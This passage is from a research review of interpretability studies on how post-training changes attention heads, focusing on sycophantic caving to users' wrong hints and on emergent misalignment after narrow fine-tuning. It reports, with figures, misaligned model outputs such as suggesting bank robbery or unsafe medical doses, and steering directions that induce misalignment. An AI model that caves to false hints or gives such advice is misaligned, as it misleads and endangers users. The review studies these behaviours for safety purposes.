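The formula also doesn't correct for attention having more connections than the MLPs, which makes the two hard to compare. In each layer of Mistral-7B, the researchers count two matrices for the single MLP and up to four for each of the 32 attention heads. A plain sum over connections would therefore tend to be larger for attention even if every connection changed by the same amount. The difference isn't consistent across tasks either. On a task about choosing the right pronoun, the distance was 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for the MLPs.

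Chen and colleagues cite two tables as evidence that training replaces many critical components. One varies how many other skills the model has to preserve, and the other varies how well the model knew the task beforehand. Both list accuracy, loss, distance and stability, but neither counts how many components left or joined the circuit. Distance remains well above zero when the model has no other skill to preserve, and even on questions it already answered correctly before training. The tables therefore show that training changed the circuit, but not that it replaced components.

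Some of the distance may also come from sampling. In the model trained with SFT on arithmetic, the researchers found circuits from two random fifths of the data and compared how each ranked the attention connections. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.45. If two circuits from the same model differ this much, some distance between checkpoints would appear even without training, and the paper gives no baseline for that distance.

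Another experiment gives better evidence that the important components change. The researchers identified the most important components before SFT, then trained only those. On arithmetic, this worked no better than training the same number of random components. Across nine set sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.76 with the chosen components and between 0.72 and 0.75 with random ones. Choosing components from a circuit found *after* ordinary SFT worked better. The circuit before training was evidently a poor guide to which weights needed updating. But a head can carry a new behaviour without any change to its own weights, so the experiment does not settle which heads carry it.

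### What counts as a new head

The studies use different rules for deciding what has changed. They also differ in whether they move anything from one model to the other:

| Study | What it compares | Rule | Patching between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Heads | At least 1% of the circuit's performance | Yes, head outputs |
| Yang and colleagues | MLP neurons | Effect on a toxicity direction | Yes, average activations |
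| Gupta and Gupta | Heads | Eight largest effects | No, but they apply one direction to several models |
| Park and colleagues | Heads | A connection above a threshold | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Connections | Sum of all changes | No |

Whether post-training appears to reuse old heads or recruit new ones can depend entirely on the rule for selecting heads. Suppose a model has eight heads with effects between 3 and 10 on some task, and 20 others with an effect of 0.08. Training then doubles every effect. A list of the top eight heads stays the same, which looks like complete reuse. With a threshold of 0.1, the other 20 heads enter the circuit at 0.16, which looks like large-scale recruitment even though training only amplified existing effects. A top-eight list can also hide real recruitment, since it would miss 20 heads that were inactive before training and now each make a modest contribution.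 The results of Gupta and Gupta and of Park and colleagues could therefore both hold for the same model.

The result also depends on whether one counts heads or connections. In the box task, five heads that fetched objects in Llama-7B appeared in a different group after arithmetic training, which would count as several changed connections but no changed heads. A head can have hundreds of possible connections, so comparing connections gives many more chances to find a difference. A model that keeps its heads but changes how they work together would look stable to Gupta and Gupta but unstable to Chen and colleagues.

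Patching the new and old heads separately would avoid both problems, but the box-task study did not do this, and none of the three studies from 2025 and 2026 reports doing it. Only the experiment that zeroed the SFT heads seems to have removed the supposedly new heads from the original model, and the result was evidence against calling them new.

Even with a shared definition, the answer would probably vary with the task. Like GPT-2 on the naming task, the prompt-following model could already do the job sometimes, which makes reuse likely. Chen and colleagues found attention distances of 0.89 to 1.12 on three tasks that the model did well before SFT, and 1.35 to 1.89 on three that it did badly. This fits the idea that weaker skills require more new heads, but a weak skill also leaves more room to strengthen existing heads, and their measure counts both kinds of change equally.

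The training recipe matters too, but existing comparisons don't separate its effect from that of the size of the behavioural change. In the prompt-following study, GRPO left the top heads in place, but it also hardly changed the behaviour. One likely reason for the small change is that the sampled answers all received the same reward on 61% of the training questions, so those questions gave GRPO no training signal. A recipe that changes behaviour little will also recruit few heads. To show that RL reuses heads more than SFT does, a study would have to compare models that had improved by about the same amount.

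## Why do aligned models give in to a user's wrong hint?

Most studies of post-training compare a starting model with a finished one, so they can't show which stage changed a head or whether that change altered the behaviour. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues follow one set of heads through SFT, DPO and RL. They also patch attention patterns between successive checkpoints to see whether the behaviour transfers too.

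Giving in to a user's wrong hint is a simple form of sycophancy. A model that correctly answers C to a multiple-choice question may switch to B if the user adds "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that human raters like agreement, so training on their preferences rewards it. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that the evidence for this is mostly observational and does not cleanly separate the possible causes. The explanation also leaves open whether training creates new mechanisms for agreeing or makes more use of those learned in pretraining.

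### Cues, caving and susceptibility

A cue is text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. Gupta and colleagues use four main types:

- a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- an earlier copy of the same question with a wrong answer attached

A model caves when it answers a question correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it. The caving rate is normally the number of these switches divided by the number of questions the model gets right without the cue. It ranges from 4% to 98% across the aligned models and cue types.

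Susceptibility also registers smaller shifts. If $X$ is the cued option,

$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{with cue}) - p(X \mid \text{without cue})$$

Suppose a cue raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.3 while C remains the most likely answer at 0.5. The model has not caved, but its susceptibility is 0.2.

### A few heads behind four kinds of cue

To find the heads involved, the researchers first patched within each aligned model. They replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue, then counted how many answers returned to the correct option. Patching the eight best heads together reversed 92% of held-out switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, pooled over the four cue types. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high because the researchers had also used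 a fifth of its test cases to select the heads.

The other two models match this pattern less closely. In Gemma-2-2B, seven heads reversed 80% of switches, but the researchers tested only suggested answers. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the best eight heads reversed 44%, so the effect is more spread out.

The four cue types also share heads, at least in the two models where the researchers checked this. They chose eight heads using three cue types and tested them on the fourth. The heads reversed 81% to 98% of the switches in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) likewise found that three modes of sycophancy use largely overlapping heads, although the model represents each mode differently.

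Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into readers and writers. A reader attends from the last token most often to the letter of the cued option. A writer usually attends elsewhere, but patching it reverses many switches. There is only thin evidence that readers pick up the hint and writers pass it on to the answer, as the names suggest. The cued letter also labels one of the options, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose that option anyway. The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only one when they held the writers fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, or three with the writers fixed, so the writers also pass on signals from other heads.

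### Copying the base model's weights

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their base-model weights should reduce caving. To test this, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output matrices for three reader heads and three writer heads into the aligned model. They measured caving here as the share of all cued prompts answered with the cued option, on questions chosen because an aligned model had caved on them.

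In Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 0.80 before the copy and 0.81 to 0.82 afterwards, even when the researchers copied a whole attention layer. Copying the keys and values that these heads share with others also made no difference. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell only from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.99.

This is good evidence that the difference between the base and aligned models is not in the copied weights. The difference could still come from changes elsewhere, such as in the earlier layers whose output these heads read. The test also doesn't show whether the heads followed cues in the base model.

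The positive control points to those earlier layers. Copying the MLPs of the first two layers from the SFT model into the base model raised caving in chat format from 0.21 to 0.57, and copying the first twelve layers in full raised it to 0.90. This shows that copied weights can change the behaviour, but not that a change confined to six heads would have been detectable, because the control copied far more parameters than the test did, and in the opposite direction.

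### Why the chat format misleads

Four of the six base models in the study could hardly answer questions in the chat template, the format researchers usually use to test aligned models. Even without a cue, they got only 11% to 16% of the questions right. A model can give in only on questions it would otherwise answer correctly, so few usable questions remained. All the models can read plain text, and the comparison between base and aligned models looks very different in that format. For each format, the table covers only questions that both models answered correctly without the cue.

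| Model family | Plain text: base | Plain text: aligned | Questions | Chat: base | Chat: aligned | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 93 | 0% | 62% | 37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 207 | 2% | 37% | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 173 | 0% | 48% | 40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 254 | 46% | 15% | 207 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 294 | 21% | 15% | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 142 | 19% | 77% | 31 |

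In chat format, post-training appears to make four model families cave to a user's wrong hint. In plain text, the aligned models caved significantly less than their base models in four of the six families. Only OLMo-2 caved more after post-training, and the increase was not significant when the researchers scored generated text instead of letter probabilities.

An earlier study with the same lead author reached a different conclusion using chat prompts. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 11 switches in the Llama base model and about 5,950 in the instruct model, and attributed most of the susceptibility to alignment tuning. The later comparison shows that much of this difference may have come from the prompt format.

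In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, including those of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. When they began the assistant's reply with "Answer:", the base models also responded to hints inside a chat template. Base models may therefore have trouble mainly with beginning an answer in a chat, rather than with using the hint.

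Aligned models may cave less often in plain text because they hold their answers more firmly, even if they give hints just as much weight. Yao and colleagues distinguish how far a hint moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a hint shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the wrong option in both a base model and an aligned model. The base model will switch if its right answer led by 1.5, but the aligned model will not if its right answer led by 5. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, with only small changes in accuracy on most of the question sets.

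Base models already favoured some sources over others too, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each of five model lineages on each of four datasets. The base model and its released descendant favoured the same source in 196 of the 200 cases.

### What 200 ordinary examples can do

If base models already follow hints in plain text, post-training may only need to bring that behaviour into the chat format. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA for 50 steps on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no hints. On questions where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had given in to the hint, the LoRA-trained models picked the hinted option 86% to 94% of the time across three random samples of examples. The full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Even with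 200 coding examples instead, the rate was 81% to 91%.

These rates include questions that the new models would have got wrong anyway. Without a cue, those models answered only 48% to 54% correctly, compared with 73% for the SFT model. A fairer test used 383 prompts that the researchers chose without looking at any model's answers. Susceptibility in chat format was 0.06 in the base model and 0.47 in both the model trained on 200 examples and the full SFT model.

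The new caving also depends on the eight heads found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Patching them reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on general examples and 37% to 58% in those trained on code, while patching random heads reversed at most 4%. Patching the three readers alone also reversed at most 4%, which is another reason to doubt that they play the central role their name implies.

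Some of the effect appears without further training. Putting eight ordinary chat exchanges before the question raised the base model's susceptibility from 0.06 to 0.14, while the same text without the user and assistant roles gave 0.04. The researchers also took the average difference between the SFT and base models' residual streams at layer 12, on prompts without cues, and added it to the base model at the last token. Adding this vector raised caving from 18% to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT model, while a random vector had no effect. The shifted model answered only 40% of questions correctly without a cue, so it reproduced the SFT model's caving much better than its accuracy.

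These results make it plausible that following hints in chat is a side effect of learning to act as an assistant. A small amount of generic training is enough to produce the behaviour, though full SFT may produce it in a different way.

### The last stage of training

Gupta and colleagues found that susceptibility rose in the final step, from DPO to RL, in 12 of 13 comparisons across Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. The increases were modest, from 0.009 to 0.116, and 11 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This RL stage rewards answers that a fixed procedure can check, so a direct reward for pleasing human raters is an unlikely cause. The study doesn't establish what in the RL training produced the increase.

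The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where susceptibility changed by −0.001 (95% confidence interval ±0.002). But the relative weight change from RL was 45 times smaller in that model than in the 8-billion-parameter version, so the result is weak evidence about whether RL increases susceptibility in large models.

Different training recipes can also push the same base model in different directions. Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about 0.15 less susceptible than the final Tulu-3-8B, which started from the same base. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces Olmo 3's rise in sycophantic agreement after DPO to the models that wrote the training responses. Across 15 DPO runs, the trained model became more sycophantic when the writer of the preferred responses was more sycophantic than the writer of the rejected ones.

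### Swapping attention patterns

To find out how RL strengthened the effect of cues, Gupta and colleagues exchanged only the attention patterns between the DPO and RL checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They did this in the six layers directly below the lowest layer with a reader head (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo).

When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved susceptibility 72% to 73% of the way to the donor's level in Tulu and 61% to 62% in OLMo. It worked about equally well in both directions, and answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. The tests used 57 and 54 held-out questions. For two other types of cue, the swap closed 48% to 78% of the gap in susceptibility in the three cases where the gap was measurable.

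The researchers also swapped the queries, keys and values of these layers separately. The table gives recovery for the two directions.

| What the recipient gets from the donor | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Queries only | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys only | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

In OLMo, the queries alone account for most of the effect. The change in Tulu is more evenly spread, and values matter more than the researchers had predicted. In Tulu, adding one fixed vector per layer to the last token's query worked as well as swapping in the donor's queries, so RL seems to have shifted those queries in much the same way on every prompt. In OLMo, a fixed vector reproduced less than half the query effect.

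The swap shows that changed attention in these six layers can account for much of the new behaviour, but training may have made the underlying change in an earlier layer.

### The control that failed

Replacing the attention patterns of six layers could disturb a model in many ways, so the researchers also swapped the patterns in random sets of layers. They had decided beforehand that the chosen layers should have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. Tulu did not meet this threshold, since two random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the chosen layers.

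Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains Tulu's main writer head. Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference, and swapping it together with the six chosen layers moved 88% to 89%. The effects of layer 17 and the six layers overlap heavily, as expected if the lower layers act partly by changing where layer 17 attends.

The researchers then drew 20 new random sets in each model, excluding the chosen layers, the reader layers and the writer layer. None moved as much as 30% of the difference in either direction. These controls make it unlikely that any large disturbance would produce the effect. They don't restore the original claim that the six layers stand out from all others, because the researchers excluded layer 17 only after seeing what it did. A fairer conclusion is that the difference passes through a middle region of the network that includes both the six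 layers and layer 17.

### Changing the readers is not enough

The readers attend to the cued letter more often after RL, so it would be natural to conclude that they cause the extra caving. Gupta and colleagues tested this by changing how much attention goes to the cue. They multiplied the attention weight on every cue token by $\lambda$ and rescaled all the weights so that they still summed to one. If a head gives the cue a total weight of $a$, the new total is

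$$a' = \frac{\lambda a}{\lambda a + (1-a)}$$

For example, with $a = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1.7$, the cue's share rises to about 0.30. The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the readers in one checkpoint attended to the cued letter as often as those in the other, without looking at the model's answers.

Doing this only at the three reader heads moved susceptibility 36% to 37% of the way in OLMo. In Tulu, it moved susceptibility slightly in the wrong direction (−4% and −9%), even though the readers' attention changed as planned. Scaling all heads in the six layers below moved susceptibility 75% to 99% of the way. The controls for this scaling are weak because scaling random layers barely changed the readers' attention, so the comparison isn't fair. But the Tulu result still shows that a head's attention can track a behaviour closely without controlling it.

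The six layers already matter before post-training. In the Llama base model, raising their attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal strength steadily increased susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.23. Turning this attention down reduces sycophancy, but it also makes the model ignore good advice. Reducing attention to the cue by 90% in every layer of Gemma-2-2B removed 75% of the caving that wrong hints added and 76% of the accuracy that correct hints added.

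### Opinion heads before and after post-training

These experiments do not clearly separate heads that carry the user's hint from heads that choose the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, added a condition to tell them apart. In one version of a question, the user wrongly states that the answer is B. In another, the user states no opinion, but the researchers swap the option labels so that B is the right answer. The model says B both times. The researchers then patched each head with its output from the original question. A head that matters in both cases probably handles the answer, while one that matters only in the first probably carries the user's opinion.

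In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the answer heads are in layer 17 and above, and the opinion heads are in earlier layers. Patching four opinion heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. Chen and colleagues also moved the outputs of each type of head to an unrelated question. The opinion heads' outputs raised the probability of the originally suggested answer only about a fifth as much as the answer heads' outputs did. Opinion heads therefore seem to carry mainly a pointer to the option the user named, as some heads in the box task carry a position instead of an object.

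These layers fit the swap experiment quite well. The opinion begins to affect the last token at around layer 12, within the band that Gupta and colleagues swapped in Tulu, a model with the same architecture and base model. Gupta and colleagues' main writer is in layer 17, one of Chen and colleagues' answer layers, so it may mostly help to select an answer.

Chen and colleagues also compared the Llama base and instruct models, which shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest answer heads. The answer heads' average effect was almost the same in both models (0.117 and 0.118). The instruct model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model but only 0.051 in the base model. The researchers conclude that post-training amplified the opinion heads and left answer retrieval almost unchanged.

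The doubling is probably an overestimate. Choosing the heads that are strongest in the instruct model favours those that happen to score high there, and the fitted slope across all early heads was only 1.33. Some of the difference could also come from the format, since the base model read plain text while the instruct model read a chat prompt. The researchers did not move any activations or weights between the two models, which would have tested whether the stronger heads cause more caving.

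A behaviour can also decline while the heads associated with it still affect the answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports this for sycophancy, which fell roughly tenfold between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. Chen and colleagues suspect that those heads track whether a statement is true rather than what the user thinks.

### Beyond lettered options

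Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a single letter. Gupta and colleagues also tried open trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. Patching the heads they had identified reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2B, compared with at most 7.1% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reversed only 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. However, Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama were the same for trivia and multiple-choice questions. The results are compatible if the opinion heads work in both settings while some of Gupta and colleagues' heads specialise in choosing letters.

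The idea of a shared circuit fits bare pushback less well. When a user only asks "Are you sure?" and names no alternative, four of Llama's ten strongest early heads are the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others seem to suppress the original answer. Gupta and colleagues found more overlap in their two-turn test, where patching the heads they had identified reversed 75% of retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama. But the fixed reply that followed the challenge named another option in about 40% of cases, so many of those conversations also contained a hint.

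Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, also found that a small set of middle-layer heads affects how models respond to such challenges. Steering those heads in Llama-3.2-3B cut the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%. They studied only released models, so the result cannot show whether the heads had this role before post-training.

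The behaviour probably did not come from pretraining. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers when challenged without a reason or an alternative, while every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base did, even when both had held them equally firmly. For this kind of sycophancy, the claim that post-training only adjusts an existing circuit has much less support.

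## Which heads carry misbehaviour learned from narrow training?

Training on a few hundred ordinary chat examples was enough to make a base model follow wrong hints in chat, although none of the examples contained a hint. Emergent misalignment is a more harmful case of training affecting behaviour that its data doesn't cover. A model that learns to give bad advice in one field starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. Two small studies from 2026 looked for the heads involved by replacing head outputs in a misaligned model with those of its base model, which in both studies was already instruction-tuned.

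### From bad advice to broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Most of this behaviour disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it.

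Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

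Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count a model's behaviour as emergent misalignment only if both the prompt and the misaligned content fall outside the training domain, and the change is not just a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice therefore doesn't meet the definition merely by giving more bad medical advice. Only one of the two head-replacement studies tests for misbehaviour in this wider sense.

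Measured rates of misaligned answers also depend heavily on the test. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, use a common version with eight non-medical questions and 100 answers to each. A second language model judges the answers, as in Haseeb and Tahir's study, but the coherence score needed for an answer to count as misaligned is 50 in *TAME* and 70 in Haseeb and Tahir's study, so their rates are not directly comparable. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on a broader set of 48.

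### Ranking heads by a misalignment direction

Haseeb and Tahir trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. On 168 prompts outside the training domains, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers first built a misalignment direction for each layer of each model. They took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and averaged the model's residual stream over the tokens of each answer. A layer's direction was the average difference between the misaligned and aligned answers at that layer.

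To choose the layer at which to measure the direction, they compared how closely the base and fine-tuned models' residual streams aligned with it at the last token of ten other prompts. The gap between the base and fine-tuned models was largest at layer 23 for the medical and financial models. For the sports model it was marginally larger at layer 35, but the researchers used layer 23 for all three. Pushing the models further along the direction at this layer also produced more misaligned answers. In the sports model, for example, the number rose from 30 to 48 out of 80.

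Finally, they patched one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and scored it by

$$R(c) = \cos\big(h_{\text{patched}}, \hat v\big) - \cos\big(h_{\text{base}}, \hat v\big)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream after layer 23 at the last prompt token and $\hat v$ is the misalignment direction. A positive score means that the head's new output turns the base model towards the direction. A head in layer 23 or above was not eligible, which excluded 208 of the model's 576 heads, so the ranking says nothing about later heads that might turn the signal into words.

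| Training data | Five highest-ranked heads |
|---|---|
| Medical | L21H4, L21H1, L20H8, L17H3, L18H3 |
| Finance | L21H1, L21H4, L19H13, L18H3, L22H3 |
| Sports | L21H1, L21H4, L18H3, L18H0, L21H3 |

The heads L21H1, L21H4 and L18H3 appear in all three lists. If each list were drawn at random from the 368 eligible heads, the expected number of heads shared by all three lists would be about 0.001. Even if the draws were limited to layers 17 to 22, which contain all the leading heads, the expected number would be only about 0.014.

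The overlap is clearly not due to chance, but it may have less to do with misalignment than it seems. All three models started from the same base, and the researchers ranked their heads on the same prompts, using answers written by the medical model. Some heads in the base model may be well placed to affect layer 23, whatever the fine-tuning data. The researchers could have tested this by ranking the heads of a model trained on good medical advice. They trained such a model but report no ranking for it.

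On the ten prompts not used to rank the heads, patching the top five heads together closed about 22% of the gap along the direction for the medical model, 48% for the finance model and 52% for the sports model. Patching one random set of heads from the same layers closed 3% to 5%. The top five heads therefore carry a substantial part of the shift, though most of the medical model's shift comes from elsewhere.

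### Restoring five heads

In the main experiment, Haseeb and Tahir patched in the opposite direction. As each fine-tuned model wrote answers, they replaced the outputs of its five heads with the base model's. They compared this with patching ten random sets of heads per model, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the original five.

| Share of answers judged misaligned | Medical | Finance | Sports |
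|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Selected minus random, in points | −10.6 | −42.8 | −31.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | −20.2 to −1.7 | −53.9 to −31.9 | −44.7 to −19.7 |

In the financial and sports models, restoring five heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers. The answers also became slightly more coherent. Every selected set of heads outperformed all ten random sets it was compared with.

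The medical result is much weaker. The rate fell by 16 points, but random heads lowered it by more than 5, and the confidence interval for the difference nearly reaches zero. The medical heads also closed the smallest share of the gap at layer 23, so the medical model's selected heads matter least on both measurements.

All these figures come from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt in every condition, or 144 answers per condition. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the researchers resampled whole prompts when they computed the intervals. But nine prompts cannot cover much of what "misaligned" might mean. They also seem unusually provocative, since the unpatched models misbehaved 12 to 16 points more often on them than on the set of 168. One likely reason is that the researchers built the benchmark from prompts that the medical model had already given misaligned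 answers to.

### Swapping heads between misaligned models

To test whether the three models use their three shared heads for the same purpose, Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of those heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They then measured, on the same nine prompts, how strongly the recipient preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one. A recovery of 1 means the donor's heads had the same effect as the recipient's own, and 0 means they had no more effect than the base model's.

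| Donor | Into medical | Into finance | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The heads of the financial and sports models are almost interchangeable by this measure, and both sets work well in the medical model. The medical heads work less well in the other two models. These results are better evidence of a common function than the heads' matching positions, because a head with a quite different function would be unlikely to restore the preference in another model.

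The heads may still share a function broader than misalignment. The experiments did not include a donor trained on good advice. If heads from such a donor had also restored the preference, the shared function would have been something like giving advice in the style of the training data. The effects are also modest. Replacing the three heads with the base model's lowered the preference by 0.06 to 0.12 in average log-probability per token, while fine-tuning as a whole had raised it by about 0.29 on ten other prompts.

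The good-advice model served as a control for the replacement itself. Restoring the same five heads as in the medical model to their base outputs changed its preference only from −0.151 to −0.147, so base outputs in these heads don't push every model away from misaligned answers. The number of correct answers to 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one in any model, though a test that small would detect only severe damage.

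### A search that found seventeen heads

A second experiment from 2026, which its author presents as exploratory, measured how many components one has to restore before a model stops giving bad medical advice. It used two publicly released LoRA fine-tunes, one of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Masud and Parvez describe the models' training set as 7,049 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers.

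The experimenter divided the Qwen model into 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices, for a total of 1,008 units. Each slice contained 2,368 neurons, an eighth of one layer's MLP. The search then had four steps.

1. Rank all the units by how much the LoRA adapter, the learned addition to the weights, had changed them, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each of these from the base model into the fine-tuned one, and keep the units that clearly shifted multiple-choice medical answers towards the safe option.
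3. Test the remaining units on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch patches that merely damaged the model.
4. Add units one at a time, keeping each one only if the medical score improved and the science score did not fall past a limit.

The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. The experimenter then collected one written answer to each of 36 new medical questions under several conditions. A language model rated the answers without information about which condition had produced them.

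| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, told to be cautious | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Restoring the heads recovered 24 of the 27 safe answers that the model had lost through fine-tuning. For example, the patched model based a child's dose on weight instead of giving a flat 500 mg, and it treated chest tightness after a flight of stairs as a possible heart problem.

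Putting three safe example answers in the prompt worked surprisingly well for a method that needs no access to the model's internals. It produced only four fewer safe answers than the patch, but it left nine unsafe answers where the patch left one. For anyone worried about rare dangerous advice, the difference in unsafe answers matters more.

The experiment's control is less convincing than Haseeb and Tahir's. On the multiple-choice questions, restoring 17 random units raised the margin between the safe and unsafe options by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the selected heads. Nobody judged written answers with random heads restored, so there is no direct estimate of how many of the 24 recovered answers depend on which heads were restored.

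Restoring the selected heads also increased the margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Accuracy on those questions stayed at 100%. If the heads carried only bad medical advice, restoring them should hardly have affected school science. They may carry a more general tendency to favour wrong answers, which would make sense after training on thousands of them. The search could have favoured such heads, because it rejected units that lowered the science score too far but not units that raised it.

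The first search on Llama nearly failed, stopping after five units because the limit on the science score had been set for Qwen and left almost no room on Llama, which scores lower. After trying 13 settings, the experimenter loosened the limit and found 14 units. Restoring them gave 19 safe answers out of 30, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 24 for the base. Removing the limit worked equally well in a quick automatic test, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one lucky setting.

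The experimenter hopes such patches could remove misbehaviour from a fine-tuned model while preserving what it was meant to learn. These models are a poor test of that, because the bad medical advice is itself what they were trained to give. The experiment also provides little evidence about emergent misalignment as Domingues and colleagues define it, because the models were trained and judged in the same domain.

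### Is it easier to repair a model than to corrupt it?

According to the medical experiment, removing a single direction in the residual stream from the fine-tuned model repairs its behaviour, but adding that direction to the base model does not corrupt it. The experimenter obtained the direction by averaging each model's activations on medical prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Nobody patched the 17 heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model, so this result does not show whether those heads can corrupt it.

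| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Base, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the direction gained five safe answers and adding it lost five, so the two effects are the same size by that count. Two other comparisons show an asymmetry. Removal eliminated seven unsafe answers, while addition created only two. Adding a random direction also reduced the base model's safe answers by two, so only three of the five lost can be attributed to the real direction. But the experimenter did not judge written answers after removing a random direction, so only the addition result has this correction. With 15 questions, the results are compatible with either a real asymmetry or none.

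Larger studies provide evidence against a general rule. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found individual features that could induce misalignment in four open models, including the two used in the medical experiment. The strongest, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Llama and Qwen had fewer effective features. In Qwen, the feature that best induced misalignment did not consistently repair misaligned models across domains, which is the reverse of the claimed asymmetry.

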